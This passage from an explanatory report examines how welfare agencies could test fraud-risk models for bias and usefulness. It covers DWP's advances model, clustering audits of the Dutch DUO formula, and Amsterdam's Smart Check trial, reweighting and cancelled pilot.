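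None of the published comparisons covers debt, arrears or insecure housing. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions to meet the 70 per cent response rate it requires. A survey of hardship could have the same problem, since people in crisis have little reason to fill in optional forms.

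Little recent information is available. In July 2026 the department sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, according to the listing for DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the rates by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives no rates, because the department "does not use" such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The department presumably doesn't count a check on an advance as a fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all decisions. The department could still test that model for hardship before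 using it widely.

### Searching for groups nobody named

An agency without data on people's group membership can use a program to look for people whom the model treats differently. Holstege and colleagues tested this on the DUO formula, using records of students who received grants in 2014. The program started with all the students in one cluster and split it into two, each containing students with similar education, age and distance from home. It then repeatedly split whichever cluster had the most variation in who was rated high-risk, until further splits would have made the clusters too small.

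To avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones, the auditors formed the clusters from 80 per cent of the data and tested the differences on the other 20 per cent. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they were making several comparisons.

The program found three clusters among 214,599 students:

| Cluster | Share of students | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
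|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The program had no data on migration background when it formed the clusters. The auditors added the last column afterwards from the statistics office's figures. An earlier audit using those figures had found that the formula disadvantaged students with a non-European background. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

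This success is weaker than it looks, because DUO's formula used only three features and the program clustered students on the same three, so it largely rediscovered the formula. Without the statistics office, the auditors would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which anyone could have read from the scoring rules. Clustering is likely to be more useful for a model like Rotterdam's, which has 315 inputs, too many to take in at a glance.

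The clusters also don't show whether the high scores were mistaken. DUO had recorded outcomes for only 3,179 students, so the auditors compared ratings instead of errors. Holstege and colleagues recommend the method as a starting point for human experts. In a benefit agency, for example, a program might find a cluster of people who have had three recent addresses, live in one room and earn small, irregular wages. A housing adviser would probably recognise their hardship, but if people in hardship were scattered across every cluster, the program could miss them altogether.

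### Random selection, a simple rule and caseworkers

A model can treat groups fairly and still not be worth using. Agencies usually compare it with random selection, which is easy to beat. A simple rule is a better comparison because the agency could use it without training a model.

In the rent-mismatch example, suppose a mismatch adds 5 points to a claim's risk of being wrong and the agency can investigate 50 of its 1,000 claimants.

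| How the agency picks 50 people | Wrong claims found | People in hardship on the list |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.4 | 15 |
| At random from those with a rent mismatch | 5.4 | 15 |
| Highest scores, using moves and mismatches | 7.4 | 33 |

The model finds more than twice as many wrong claims as random selection. The simple rule achieves half of that gain without sending investigators to more people in hardship than random selection does. An agency would learn this only if it also compared the model with the simple rule. It might still prefer the model, but it would have to argue that finding two more wrong claims justifies putting 18 more people in hardship on the list.

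DWP claims that its advances model is about three times as effective as a random sample, based on a ratio of 2.9. It describes the sample as a mix of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample at least half the model's hit rate. DWP therefore probably sampled the same fraction of each group or weighted the results. An agency needs to publish such details if it wants outsiders to rely on the number.

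The absolute gain can also be small. According to Trendall, the model directly saved under £5 million in three years. Annual losses from fraud on advances had fallen from a possible £100 million to between zero and £60 million, mostly because of other measures. An agency should also compare a planned model with such measures.

If a model will replace caseworkers' judgement, the most important comparison is between its mistakes and theirs. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' mistakes by group while it was building Smart Check, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

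### Amsterdam's trial without consequences

In a silent trial, an agency scores real claims but doesn't act on the scores. Investigators can then check the flagged claims without affecting anyone's payments. Amsterdam did something close to this with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city hoped to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included the number of addresses on file, a person's assets and earlier applications for benefits, but not gender or nationality. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

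For the trial, the city scored applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged. The results had no consequences for the applicants. The trial was a much better test than scoring the training cases again. However, investigators apparently didn't re-examine the applications the model passed, so the trial gave weaker evidence about errors the model missed.

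The model did badly. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. How bad a result looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
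| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistaken flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the fourth measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations. It called this measure the false positive share, a name that others use for the fourth. The aim was reasonable, but the city could not equalise all four measures at once, because the groups had different shares of applications worth investigating.

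The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch files and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so these files can't have been typical. A model tested on files like these may give very different results for ordinary applicants.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contains 100 files from people with a Western nationality, of which 40 were worth investigating, and 100 from people with a non-Western nationality, of which 60 were. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 cases worth investigating. The designers adjust the weights of the remaining files in the opposite direction, so that each group still counts as 100.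 Guessing nationality from other features then no longer improves the predictions of a program trained on the weighted data.

The method treats the difference between 40 and 60 as something the model should not learn, whether it came from biased caseworkers or from real errors. It also corrects only for the groups the designers name. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background.

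On the trial data, reweighting made the share of people wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But full-time parents fared worse after the correction. The first model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other applicants. The city had not looked at parents, and the journalists discovered this later.

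The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then started a live pilot. Neither the city nor the journalists describe a second trial on new applications, without consequences for applicants, to check that the correction had lasted.

### The live pilot and its cancellation

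Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer.

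Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low because the training data contained so many applications worth investigating. The city could have discovered this by running a silent trial on a few weeks of ordinary applications and counting the flags. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the journalists don't claim to know its cause.

Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women identically. If both percentages were doubled, the gap would be just statistically significant. The pilot was too small to show whether the model treated men and women differently, unless wrong flags were very common.

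In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test for about another year, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed to end the project the following April.

Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He had a point, because nobody had shown that the old process was fairer. But that was not a good reason to keep using a model that flagged more people and had no proven advantage.

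### Two accounts of the same pilot

A 2024 article on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists, however, found that the model flagged more people and was hardly any better at picking applications worth investigating.

These accounts can't both be right if they describe the same comparison. If caseworkers flag 100 people and are wrong about 50, a model that flags 150 with the same hit rate is wrong about 75. The city may have used a different baseline, such as its earlier trial. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the counts behind it. But the city ran the calculations for them to protect applicants' privacy. When it repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its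 own earlier results. An agency should archive the exact data and model used in every test.

The city's view that the evidence on bias was inconclusive is easier to defend, because the pilot was small. The comparison with caseworkers was also weak. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process. According to the register, an employee checked applications after the model flagged them, which is a safeguard but doesn't show whom caseworkers would have picked on their own.

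The sources disagree even on the pilot's dates. The register announced a pilot from April to July 2023 but gives September as the end date. Openresearch.amsterdam dates it from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The most likely explanation is that the project formally began in April and the model started scoring live applications in June.

All these accounts leave out hardship. The groups in the journalists' data were based on gender, age, nationality and parenthood. Suppose Smart Check scored 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and each group included 100 frequent movers. If it wrongly flagged 50 of the movers and 50 of the other 900 applicants in each group, it would pass the city's test because the error rate would be 10 per cent for both groups. Yet it would have wrongly flagged half of the frequent movers and less than 6 per cent of everyone else.

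The number of addresses was one of Smart Check's inputs, so the city had a reason to check for this, although nobody has shown that it happened. With data it already had, the city could have read the effect of extra addresses directly from the model and compared how often the model wrongly flagged people with one address and people with several.

### Matching tests to recorded faults

Most of the faults that researchers, courts and journalists have found in these systems could have been found earlier. The table lists some of them, each with a test that might have revealed it.

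| Recorded fault | Test that could have caught it | What the agency needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt invented income for people with irregular work | Change when one person earned the money, but not the yearly total | One invented record |
| Rotterdam's model gave high scores to mothers with money problems | Change several inputs together in copied records | The model and old records |
| DUO's formula singled out students with a non-European background | Measure proxy strength, or cluster students and then compare backgrounds | Scores and figures from the statistics office |
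| DWP's model wrongly referred people aged 55 to 65 too often | Compare error rates by age | Ages and outcomes for a random sample |
| Rotterdam's model did far worse in the field than on old cases | Compare with random selection | Investigators who don't know how each person was chosen |
| Michigan's system made false findings of fraud | Run it silently and have staff review its findings | About 100 findings, since most were wrong |
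| Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did | Run it silently on ordinary applications | A few weeks of applications |
| Smart Check's bias reversed after reweighting | Repeat the trial without consequences | Probably several thousand new applications |
| A Latin American child-welfare model predicted family separation instead of harm | None of these, if the test uses the model's own target | A separate measure of harm |
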